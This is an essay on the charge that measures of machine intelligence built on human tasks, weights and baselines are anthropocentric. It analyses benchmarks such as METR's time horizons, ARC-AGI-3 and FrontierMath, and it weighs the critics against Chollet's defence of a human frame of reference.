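# The anthropocentrism objection to human-referenced measures of machine intelligence

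## How a measure of intelligence depends on the choice of tasks

A measure of machine intelligence gives an AI system a score or a level based on how well it does on a set of tasks. The tasks may include solving school mathematics problems, fixing a faulty program, retelling a story or working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Researchers use such measures to compare systems, track progress from year to year, and judge how far the field is from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's.

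Most of these measures depend on people in some way. Their designers pick tasks that people do, rate difficulty by how hard people find the tasks, or use what a person can achieve as the standard. Critics call this anthropocentrism. They object that such a measure defines intelligence as likeness to humans, and so overlooks abilities that are foreign to us or beyond us. To judge the objection, we need to know exactly where the measurement depends on people, and a simple formula helps to show this.

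### The score as a weighted sum

Written out, a typical measure is

M(system) = Σ weight(task) × score(system, task)

The sign Σ means "add this up over all the tasks". The final grade on a school-leaving certificate is calculated in the same way. The tasks are the subjects, the score is the pupil's mark in a subject, and the weight is the share of the final grade that the school gives that subject.

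The ranking of two pupils can depend on how their school weights each subject. Anna has 90 marks in mathematics and 50 in French, while Ben has 60 and 75. If the subjects count equally, Anna's average is higher, at 70 to Ben's 67.5. If French counts for 70% of the total, Ben leads by 70.5 to 62, although neither pupil's knowledge has changed. Only a pupil who does at least as well in every subject, and better in one, comes out ahead whatever the weights. AI systems are usually far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others, a pattern that researchers call "jagged", so their overall ranking against people depends a good deal on the weights.

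A measure's task distribution is the set of tasks together with each task's share of the total. Its weighting is the rule that fixes those shares. Leaving a task out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, just as a school that does not grade music gives a pupil no credit for playing the violin well. In a human-referenced measure, an ability at tasks with zero weight is an off-list competence.

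### Where people enter the formula

A measure is human-referenced if its designers take the task list, the weights, the unit of difficulty or the pass mark from people. Many current measures are human-referenced in several of these ways.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its choice of what to test on the psychology of human abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides that standard into ten components using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on human test results. The components include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and the processing of sound. The definition deliberately excludes motor skills, touch and specialised know-how of economic value.

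ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. It puts a system into small game worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. The games require no schooling or profession, but people can solve every one of them, and games that no human can solve are deliberately excluded. Chollet has argued that a test of general intelligence should cover a human range of tasks, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

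Once the list exists, each entry needs a weight. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten components 10%, to favour breadth. By their count, GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. If memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine components shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop to about 32%. If storage were left out, it would rise to 63%. Equal weighting is also a choice, and its effect depends on how the theory divides the mind, since splitting one component into two would give that ability twice the weight of any other.

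The method of combining the domain scores is also a choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the plain average used here because it lets excellence in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. This is a fair criticism of a measure of generality, but a better way of combining the ten domains would not make the list of domains any less human-referenced.

Some measures also use human performance as the unit of difficulty. The best-known is the time horizon, introduced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its stated aim is to express what AI systems can do in terms of human capabilities. METR rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

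METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the chance that the system completes it, and β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. These are human hours, and the AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes, so the horizon is not the time that an AI can work on its own, as people often assume. The horizon is not literally a weighted sum, but it needs the same inputs,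 including a task list and a weight for each task in the fit.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not always make it harder for AI systems by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the fitted difficulty for AI systems hardly rises as tasks take people longer. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The horizons also depend on which people are timed. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor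 of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, the figure forecasters quote most, changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. Human time therefore seems to be an unreliable measure of a system's current ability but a much more reliable measure of how fast systems are improving.

METR's time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects that horizons across all economically valuable work would differ by several orders of magnitude. After enlarging its suite in January, METR (2026) wrote that the work had highlighted how important it is to define the distribution of tasks being measured. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended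 tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

ARC-AGI-3 uses a different human unit, the number of actions a person takes to finish a level. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat that baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of AGI, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

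The same trial showed that a score depends on what counts as the "system" in the formula. With the same games and human baseline, Astra scored 62.7% when the software connecting it to the game let it carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%, again with the software that preserved hidden reasoning.

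The last choice is the pass mark, the point at which a performance counts as success or a total counts as general intelligence. METR usually sets the mark at success half the time, and the time horizon it reports is sensitive to that choice. If β in the curve above were 1, a system with a horizon of two hours at 50% would have one of 30 minutes at 80% and little more than a minute at 99%. For open-ended work, the mark may simply be someone's judgment. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful.

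Levels of AGI, a scheme that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, defines its levels almost entirely by human performance. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is Competent if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, Expert at the 90th and Virtuoso at the 99th. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists Exceptional in place of Virtuoso. The top level, Superhuman, requires performance beyond that of all humans.

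Google DeepMind has since developed the approach in more detail in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties and proposes testing people and machines on the same tasks under the same conditions. A system's result in each faculty is the percentage of the human sample that it outperforms. The sample is meant to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a lower bar than the "skilled adults" of the earlier scheme. METR's professionals are a third group. A system can therefore reach "human level" by one of these standards and fall short by another.

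A human pass mark also limits how high a system can score. A system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample gets the same percentile as one that beats them a thousandfold. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, mathematics contributes at most 10% of the total score, however far a system surpasses a well-educated adult at it. They intend this limit because they want to identify human-level AI, not rank systems that go beyond it.

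### What people can do and what people want done

Describing a task as "taken from people" can mean that it is human-performable (people can carry it out themselves) or that it is human-valued (people want its result, whether or not they can produce it). Confusing these meanings quickly leads to errors in the dispute over anthropocentrism.

Most familiar work, such as translating a letter or fixing a program, is both something people can do and something they value. Predicting protein structures is only something they value. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely governs what the protein does in the body. Biologists and drug developers want to know that shape, but nobody can work it out by looking at the sequence of amino acids. A laboratory can find it by experiment, often after months of work, but measuring the shape is a different task from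 predicting it. The example also shows that whether people can perform a task depends on their tools and time. A person with a computer can do sums that a person with a pencil cannot, which is why Burnell and colleagues want human participants to have the same tools as the AI systems.

Conversely, humans can perform some tasks that hardly anyone needs done. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are an example, and their only use is as evidence about the player.

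Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make the same distinction when they sort definitions of AGI by scope. Their four classes are anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. They prefer "anything important" because, they argue, many highly useful tasks are ones people cannot do. In the terms used here, they would drop the requirement that tasks be human-performable but keep the requirement that they be human-valued, so the measure would still depend on what people want.

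Tying a measure to human performance affects its formula differently from tying it to what people value. When no person can do a task, there is no human completion time or percentile, so the unit of difficulty and the pass mark have to come from somewhere else. For protein structure prediction, they can come from comparing the predicted shape with the measured one. METR already faces a mild form of this problem because it lacks reliable human times for some of its tasks and uses experts' estimates instead. Even when human performance is no longer a guide to difficulty, what people value can still determine which tasks are included and how they are weighted.

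Any finite list of tasks gives zero weight to most of what a machine could conceivably do. In a human-referenced measure, people's abilities or interests determine which tasks get zero weight, and the question is whether this makes it a poor measure of intelligence or a sensible one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that makes no reference to people, which they named universal intelligence. It covers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. One dispute is whether their weighting, or any other, can be independent of the observer who chose it. Another dispute, a factual one, is whether machines have or could develop abilities to which human lists give no weight, and whether some of those abilities might be dangerous.

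## The objection: human task lists reward likeness to humans

The complaint that human-referenced measures reward likeness to humans is at least 35 years old, though critics have meant different things by it.

### Early versions of the complaint

Preston (1991), in *AI, anthropocentrism, and the evolution of ‘intelligence’*, drew partly on the field's own textbooks to argue that AI researchers had started out with a highly human-centred idea of intelligence. Davion (2002), in *Anthropocentrism, Artificial Intelligence, and Moral Network Theory*, reprints several definitions that Preston collected. In one from 1968, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky describes AI as the science of making machines do what would take intelligence if men did it. A definition like this relies on the reader's existing idea of which human activities take intelligence.

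Early researchers mostly thought of intelligence as abstract reasoning, such as algebra and logic. They wrongly expected seeing and moving to be easier, since animals can do both. Programs could solve fairly advanced algebra problems but could not follow a story that a three-year-old understands, or work out how to get a cat out from under a bed. Preston concluded that most intelligent behaviour depends on abilities we share with other animals, and that these are on the whole more complex than the uniquely human ones. Preston also thought that work on perception and common sense was correcting the field's idea of intelligence. Davion considered the old idea more durable than Preston did, and traced it to a Western habit of ranking reason above nature.

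Seeing and walking, the abilities that Preston found missing, are things people do very well, but AI researchers had not counted them as intelligence. In 2026, people who believe that AGI has already arrived made the opposite charge, that it is an anthropocentric bias to insist that an intelligent system must have a body. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a philosopher replied that this charge seemed unfair. Since critics have called it anthropocentric both to leave movement out of intelligence and to require it, the label alone does little to settle whether movement should count.

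Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, noted that an IQ score only describes a person's performance relative to a group, whose average is set at 100 on the modern scale. This works for people, who are fairly alike, but it would work badly for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the average machine keeps changing as technology advances.

Legg and Hutter also objected to the content of the tests. The Stanford-Binet, a standard IQ test, covers the main areas of human reasoning both verbally and non-verbally, so as not to favour one kind of person. They called it "still very anthropocentric" because it covers only abilities that we consider important for human intelligence. Some of its tasks, such as remembering digits and doing sums, once seemed to be hallmarks of intelligence but are trivial for a computer, so they show very little about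 its intelligence. Psychologists who test animals have a similar problem. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a test that relies on sight may underrate them.

Tests designed for humans can also overestimate a machine's intelligence. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) described psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, as both the most mature discipline for evaluating intelligence and the most anthropocentric. They cited a small Perl program, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that scored relatively well on many IQ tests although it was not intelligent in any serious sense. A short test can indicate a wide range of abilities in people because those who are good at number puzzles tend to be good at much else, but this need not hold for a program. *Artificial Intelligence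 as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that a high IQ score does not show that an AI has broad abilities, and that a mistake on an easy task does not show that it lacks them.

### Circularity: calling humans general by a human standard

More recent critics have focused on the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence". People often call human intelligence general because it can handle such a wide range of tasks. This reasoning is circular if we measure that range by the tasks humans can do, because we have then already defined generality by human abilities.

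Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, illustrates the difference with an imaginary product. A company announces that it has built a human-level AI, but the system can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise your phone number when you ask it to. The developers reply that most people would fail too, so the system is human-level, as promised.

Yampolskiy then defines generality without reference to people. An agent is general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By this definition, humans are not general if a machine can learn even one task that no human can. One could identify such a task by estimating how fast people process information and showing that the task would take them more than 120 years to learn, while a fast computer could learn it in seconds.

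One example comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. He imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres into a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain relies on that arrangement. A learning program that assumed nothing about which inputs are neighbours would perform the same with either order, though not necessarily well.

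Nobody has run this experiment, but it is hard to dispute that human brains come with built-in assumptions that make some things very difficult for us to learn. However, Yampolskiy's definition is so demanding that it would also deny generality to any machine that could not learn everything that every other machine can. Humans may fall short of this standard and still be far more general than any other animal.

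LeCun also co-wrote the fullest recent version of the argument, with Goldfeder and two others. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people mix up two ideas when they call human intelligence general. One is that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, from abstract thinking to fine handwork. The other is that humans can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. The four authors reply that the adult's range looks less impressive once we ask for a symphony like one of Beethoven's, and that humans specialise well only in the sort of task that evolution prepared them for. Walking feels simple to us and chess feels hard, while the reverse is true for computers. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and they explain it by saying that our ancestors needed to walk to survive but did not need to play chess.

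Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen is obviously good at chess compared with other people, but not compared with the best computers, and it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than he does. From this they conclude that humans in general are bad at chess, and that Carlsen is good at it only by human standards. We do not notice this because we have the same limitations.

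The example is effective, but a comparison with computers is also a relative standard, and the best chess programs may be far from perfect play themselves. The example also supports less of the objection than it seems to, because people invented chess and enjoy it, so a human task list could easily include it, and a chess program would get full marks on that task. The weakness of such a list is that Carlsen might get full marks too, in which case it wouldn't show that the program plays better.

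Goldfeder and colleagues then test existing definitions of AGI against three requirements. A definition must describe something achievable, be consistent, and let researchers measure progress. All seven entries in their table fail.

Four definitions in the table fail on consistency because they apply the word "general" to a limited range of tasks. Three of these are Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of the well-educated adult, a definition by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis based on the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Two more fail on feasibility, on the argument that no system with finite resources could do well at so much. These are Legg and Hutter's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and the broad, high performance required by the Levels of AGI scheme. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous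 systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", appears twice. One entry fails because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. The other, which the table credits to the Levels of AGI paper, is the fourth definition that fails on consistency. The verdicts may differ because the table gives only one reason for each failure, even where there are several.

The infeasibility objection seems weak to me if we treat the standard as a measure rather than a goal, because a measure can include levels that no machine will ever reach.

 

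Goldfeder and colleagues support that charge with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats all others across every possible problem. But the theorem weights every problem equally and Legg and Hutter's measure does not, so the theorem does not apply directly to it.

The consistency failures mostly concern the name "AGI". If Hendrycks and colleagues called their standard "human-level AI" instead, the circularity would disappear and GPT-5 would still score 57%. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that when a word describes the goal of a whole field, a mistake in the word can misdirect the work. They believe this has already led to definitions that amount to imitating humans. This is a reasonable worry about research priorities, but it matters less for measurement, because the abilities a measure can detect depend on its tasks and weights,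 whatever its designers call it.

### Omission: a task with zero weight cannot change the score

A task with zero weight cannot change the score, because the score is a weighted sum. This is the most secure part of the objection, and an invented example shows how much such a measure can miss.

Suppose we sort tasks into three families. Family A contains tasks that people can do and value, such as fixing a program. Family B contains tasks that people value but cannot do, such as predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Family C contains tasks that people neither do nor value. We ignore tasks that people can do but do not value, such as some puzzle games. Three AI systems have the following average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last three columns give their totals under different weights.

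| System | A | B | C | Only A counts | A 70%, B 30% | All equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

X is well ahead of Y if only A counts, but Y is ahead if B counts for 30%. The order changes when B's share passes two ninths, or about 22%, because X's lead of 0.2 in A then no longer makes up for its deficit of 0.7 in B. Since A and B both consist of tasks that people value, a designer can give Y credit for its unusual strengths without including anything from C.

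Z is the more troubling case. It does as well as X in families A and B and far better in C, yet the two tie when only A counts and again when B counts for 30%. Because they differ only in C, any division of the weight between A and B gives them the same total. Someone who looked only at these totals would think the two systems equal.

How much this matters depends on what is in C. Many of its tasks must be pointless, such as memorising the position of every grain in a heap of sand, and a measure loses nothing of interest by leaving them out. But people cannot check all of C, because many of its tasks would never occur to them. Yampolskiy compares testers to the drunk who searches for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. The comparison explains how testers could miss something important, but critics need examples to give us reason to think that they have. Most of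 the examples in *Human ≠ AGI*, such as estimating a person's age from an image of the retina, seem to belong in B, because somebody wants the result.

### Scale: human units and ceilings run out

A task on the list can still cause problems if its difficulty is measured by human performance. METR's time horizon, for example, relies on task lengths, and METR calculates each length as the geometric mean of the times of everyone who completed the task (the nth root of the product of n times). If one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody completes it, the task has no length because there are no times to average.

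Failed attempts cannot establish how long a task takes people if no one can do it. METR (2026) explains that it leaves failed attempts out of its estimates because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Survival analysis, a statistical method, could make use of them, since if someone works for eight hours without finishing, the task takes longer than eight hours. But if no one can finish the task, this would only give a minimum, which would rise with every further hour of failure.

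Human time becomes an unreliable unit well before tasks become impossible. In January 2026, METR had only estimates, not measured human times, for most of its longer tasks. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Very long time horizons are also hard to interpret, because most work that takes people months involves other people, while the tasks in the suite were self-contained. METR notes that if an AI had a time horizon of three years, it would be unclear whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

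Tasks that take people an hour also vary in how difficult they are for a machine. In an earlier comparison, METR found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because the models were poor at perceiving what was on the screen. People do this so easily that it adds almost nothing to the time they take to complete a task.

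A human ceiling instead stops the score from rising while the systems keep improving. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. Expert mathematicians write and check the problems, and the hardest in FrontierMath take a specialist several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

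These figures are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The revised tier has 43 problems, two of them public. Astra's score therefore works out to 40 of the 41 private problems, so a far more capable system could solve only one more.

The test has a ceiling because the people who wrote it needed to know the answers to grade the replies, so they could only set problems that humans were able to solve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this limit by using 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. With one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of them (3%), and four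 other models solved none.

The same model scored 97.6% on one test and 3% on the other. The 3% represents two problems that no mathematician had solved, so it is a better result than it looks. It may also understate what the model can do, since a system can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) treats this as a general problem. Designers of reasoning tests used to rely on short written tasks that were easy to grade and that human experts did better than AI. That approach no longer works well, and one replacement the article suggests is to aim well above human ability. Designers can use unsolved problems, or tasks such as making a program run faster. For the second kind, the best human result is a useful comparison, but a system can beat it by any margin.

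People can remedy the scale problem wherever they can check a result they could not have produced, because the pass mark then doesn't have to depend on human performance. But people still choose the tasks. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures for their difficulty and mathematical interest, and calls the choice very personal and subjective. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge a heavy bias towards Bloom's favourite topics as well as Erdős's.

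### Whether a human list really rewards likeness

A human task list rewards likeness to humans only if a system's score rises as the system becomes more like a person, and none of the points above yet shows that it does.

A human task list need not reward likeness to humans if designers weight tasks by how much people value them. People are good at task A but cannot do B or C. System Y is less like us than system X because it is weaker at A and much stronger at tasks people cannot do. Y still scores higher overall once B counts for 30%. Under such a weighting, an AI earns credit for predicting protein structures, which no human can do.

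Weighting by what people can do comes much closer to what the critics describe. If only A counts, X leads Y, and no system gains anything from an ability that humans lack. But Z gets the same score as X despite being much less like a person, because the measure ignores Z's strange abilities rather than penalizing them. In practice, this may still push systems towards a human profile. Developers have limited money and computing power, and they have good reason to spend it all on A if only A raises the score.

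A system can also get human-level results without working in a human way. Legg and Hutter write that they do not care whether a system looks intelligent on the inside, as long as it performs well. Most human-referenced measures likewise score results regardless of method. AI systems get full credit even though, as METR reports, they usually take fewer actions than people on the tasks they complete and often write in one go code that a person would develop step by step.

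The Turing test, unlike a list of human-performable tasks, does reward likeness to humans. A machine passes if human judges cannot tell from a typed conversation that they are talking to a machine. Legg and Hutter point out that a machine may have to hide its skill at arithmetic and fake typing errors to pass. On at least one occasion a human failed the test, and a judge explained that no human being would know so much about Shakespeare. Greater ability can therefore lower the result. A list of human-performable tasks fails to register abilities unlike ours, but when its scores are combined in a weighted sum, greater ability cannot lower the total unless some weight is negative.

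### How human interests return through "utility"

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the goal of AGI with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks, because they think a checklist of skills could never be complete.

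This proposal keeps much of the human frame. The system has to exceed humans, so human performance is still a pass mark. To measure how fast a system learns, someone also has to choose tasks for it to learn and decide how much each one counts. In the example above, the proposal covers A and B but not C. If we read the scores as learning speeds, X and Z tie again.

The word "utility" excludes C. Goldfeder and colleagues say they added it to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks, and they admit that they have not defined it precisely. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions, but leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument. The definition is central to the charge of anthropocentrism, however. Economic value depends on what people will pay for, and societal agreement depends on what people think is important,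 so under either definition human interests decide which tasks belong in B and which in C.

Including B can be enough to put Y ahead of X. But a critic who objects to any human weighting should object to this one too.

Human standards can return even when researchers set out to avoid them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a prototype of a universal test, meant to give any kind of subject the same tasks and change only how they are presented. When researchers gave it to people and to some standard learning programs, the people did not clearly outperform the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, and suggested that its patterns might have been too simple or that it lacked any social behaviour. Their reaction, which most people would probably share, assumes that a valid test must place humans above such programs, and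 so it makes human performance the standard for judging the test.

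## Two defences of the human reference point

Some researchers agree that measures of machine intelligence depend on people, but think that they should. François Chollet argues that anyone who measures intelligence has to choose a range of tasks, and that the right choice is the range people are good at. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argues that human brains are general enough to learn anything a computer can compute. Hassabis was defending the word "general", not a particular test, but if the argument works, a human standard is hardly narrow.

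### Chollet's argument from scope

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks, called the scope. The efficiency depends on what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations differ from the ones it practised on. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise for the same time, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. The definition doesn't specify the scope, and Chollet's defence of a human frame is an argument about which tasks the scope should include.

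He begins with the "no free lunch" theorem but accepts that it does not settle the matter, because it counts every possible problem equally, while the laws of physics make some problems far more common than others in our universe. One method could still be good at every problem that comes up in our universe. If human intelligence were such a method, AI research would have a single answer to find, and copying the brain might be the quickest way to find it. If human intelligence works well mainly on the tasks that humans face, researchers have to say which tasks they want a machine to handle.

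Psychological tests can't show which of these is true. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. But the tests contain only tasks that people can do, so *g* doesn't show how far the ability extends beyond those tasks. Psychologists also judge whether a test is valid by whether it predicts things that people value, such as success at school. Chollet concludes that a "valid" measure of intelligence only makes sense relative to human values.

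Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness to explain how an ability can be both general and specialised. If we tested people on sprinting, marathon running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, he expects the results would correlate and reveal a general factor of fitness much like *g*. This would not mean that a very fit person could cope with any physical task, since no human body is suited to the surface of Venus or the atmosphere of Jupiter. Still, human bodies can do far more than they evolved to do. They evolved, in Chollet's deliberately crude summary, for running on the East African savanna, but people also use them to climb Mount Everest and swim across lakes. He thinks the mind is likewise surprisingly broad compared with the environments that shaped it, but very specialised compared with all conceivable tasks.

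A measure of intelligence therefore needs a stated scope. Chollet says that valuing one scope over another is entirely subjective, and doubts that people would recognise intelligence in a system whose abilities did not overlap with theirs. An octopus changes its camouflage in complex and adaptable ways, but people do not see this as intelligence. Markets and biological evolution also fit many standard definitions of intelligence, but hardly anyone calls them intelligent.

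Chollet does not deny that a very different kind of intelligence could exist or be valuable. His last premise is the practical one that, "at this time", researchers can meaningfully assess only tasks relevant to humans. He therefore concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale.

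Chollet also uses the human frame to decide what a test may assume. He wants tests to assume only the knowledge people are born with, because otherwise a designer can raise a system's score by building in knowledge of the task. He lists four kinds, based on a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge: basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and geometry. He excludes language and anything learned at school. As he points out, other primates share most of this innate knowledge, so in this respect his tests are less narrowly human than an IQ test.

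### Evidence from route puzzles

Chollet's argument depends on human intelligence being specialised, and some of his evidence is familiar from everyday life. Few of us can multiply two ten-digit numbers in our heads, and we are bad at planning more than a few years ahead. He also cites experiments on the travelling salesman problem, in which a person sees a set of points and has to find the shortest route that visits them all and returns to the start.

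There are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes through n points, ignoring the direction of travel. That is 181,440 routes for 10 points and about 61 million billion for 20. A computer that checked a thousand routes per second would take three minutes for 10 points and roughly two million years for 20.

People do surprisingly well at the travelling salesperson problem. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) describes the two experiments that Chollet relies on. On paper, 45 people drew routes through 10 points and 20 people drew routes through 20 points, with at most five minutes per puzzle. Their routes were on average 3.8% longer than the shortest route for 10 points and 6.3% longer for 20. A simple rule, always going to the nearest unvisited point, gave routes that were 6.0% and 11.5% longer than the shortest.

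The drawings suggest that people work as if they were stretching a rubber band around the whole set of points and then pulling it inwards to catch the rest. In 449 of 455 solutions, the route visited the outermost points in their order around the edge, and only 11 solutions had lines that crossed. The shortest route also follows the order of the outer points and never crosses itself, so people's natural visual strategy happens to suit the task.

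People remain good at this on larger puzzles. *Individual Differences in Optimization Problem Solving* (Chronicle, MacGregor and colleagues, 2008) analysed data in which people's routes through 30 or 40 points were about 5% to 8% longer than the shortest possible route. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Dry, Lee and colleagues, 2006) found that, on puzzles of 10 to 120 points, the time people need grows roughly in proportion to the number of points.

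Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, asked people to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest. If people use general spatial intelligence to find short routes, they should be equally good at finding long ones, because the two tasks are nearly equivalent mathematically. Every route through the same points has the same number of legs, so replacing each distance with some large number minus that distance turns the longest route into the shortest. But in both experiments, people were significantly worse at finding long routes. They also did worse than the simple rule of always going to the furthest unvisited point. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod took this as consistent with a specific, inherent ability to find short routes.

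These experiments are good evidence that untrained people bring a special-purpose skill to the puzzle. They are weaker evidence about human intelligence as Chollet defines it, because he identifies intelligence with learning new skills, and the people tested had not been trained. Anyone can follow the furthest-point rule after hearing it once. An experiment that fitted his definition better would let people practise finding long routes and record how quickly they improved.

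Newer results suggest that slower, more deliberate thinking can partly make up for a lack of instinct. In *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026) gave people puzzles with 50 cities in two colours and added a penalty for every move between colours. The eye alone is then a poor guide, since a move between neighbouring cities may carry the penalty. People's results varied much more than on ordinary puzzles, with routes between 3% and 32% too long. Some participants switched colour only twice, while one did so 22 times on average. So at least some people can still find very good routes when they can't rely on sight alone. Deliberate reasoning also seemed to matter in a study of 101 people described by Chronicle and colleagues, where performance on puzzles with 30 to 90 points correlated more strongly with verbal reasoning than with spatial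 ability.

Chollet's other main example is the number of dimensions. He writes that people are excellent at navigating and at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do either in four or more. He links this to brain cells that evolved for navigating a surface, but he does not cite an experiment in which people attempted four-dimensional puzzles. The claim is very plausible for problems people solve by picturing them. But mathematicians prove theorems about spaces with hundreds of dimensions by working with symbols, which is another case of people using deliberate reasoning to solve problems they cannot solve by perception.

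The evidence supports a moderate version of Chollet's claim. Human perception has strong built-in preferences, and people perform much better on tasks that match them. Hassabis's defence depends on a separate question, which is how far training, reasoning and tools can extend the range of tasks people do well.

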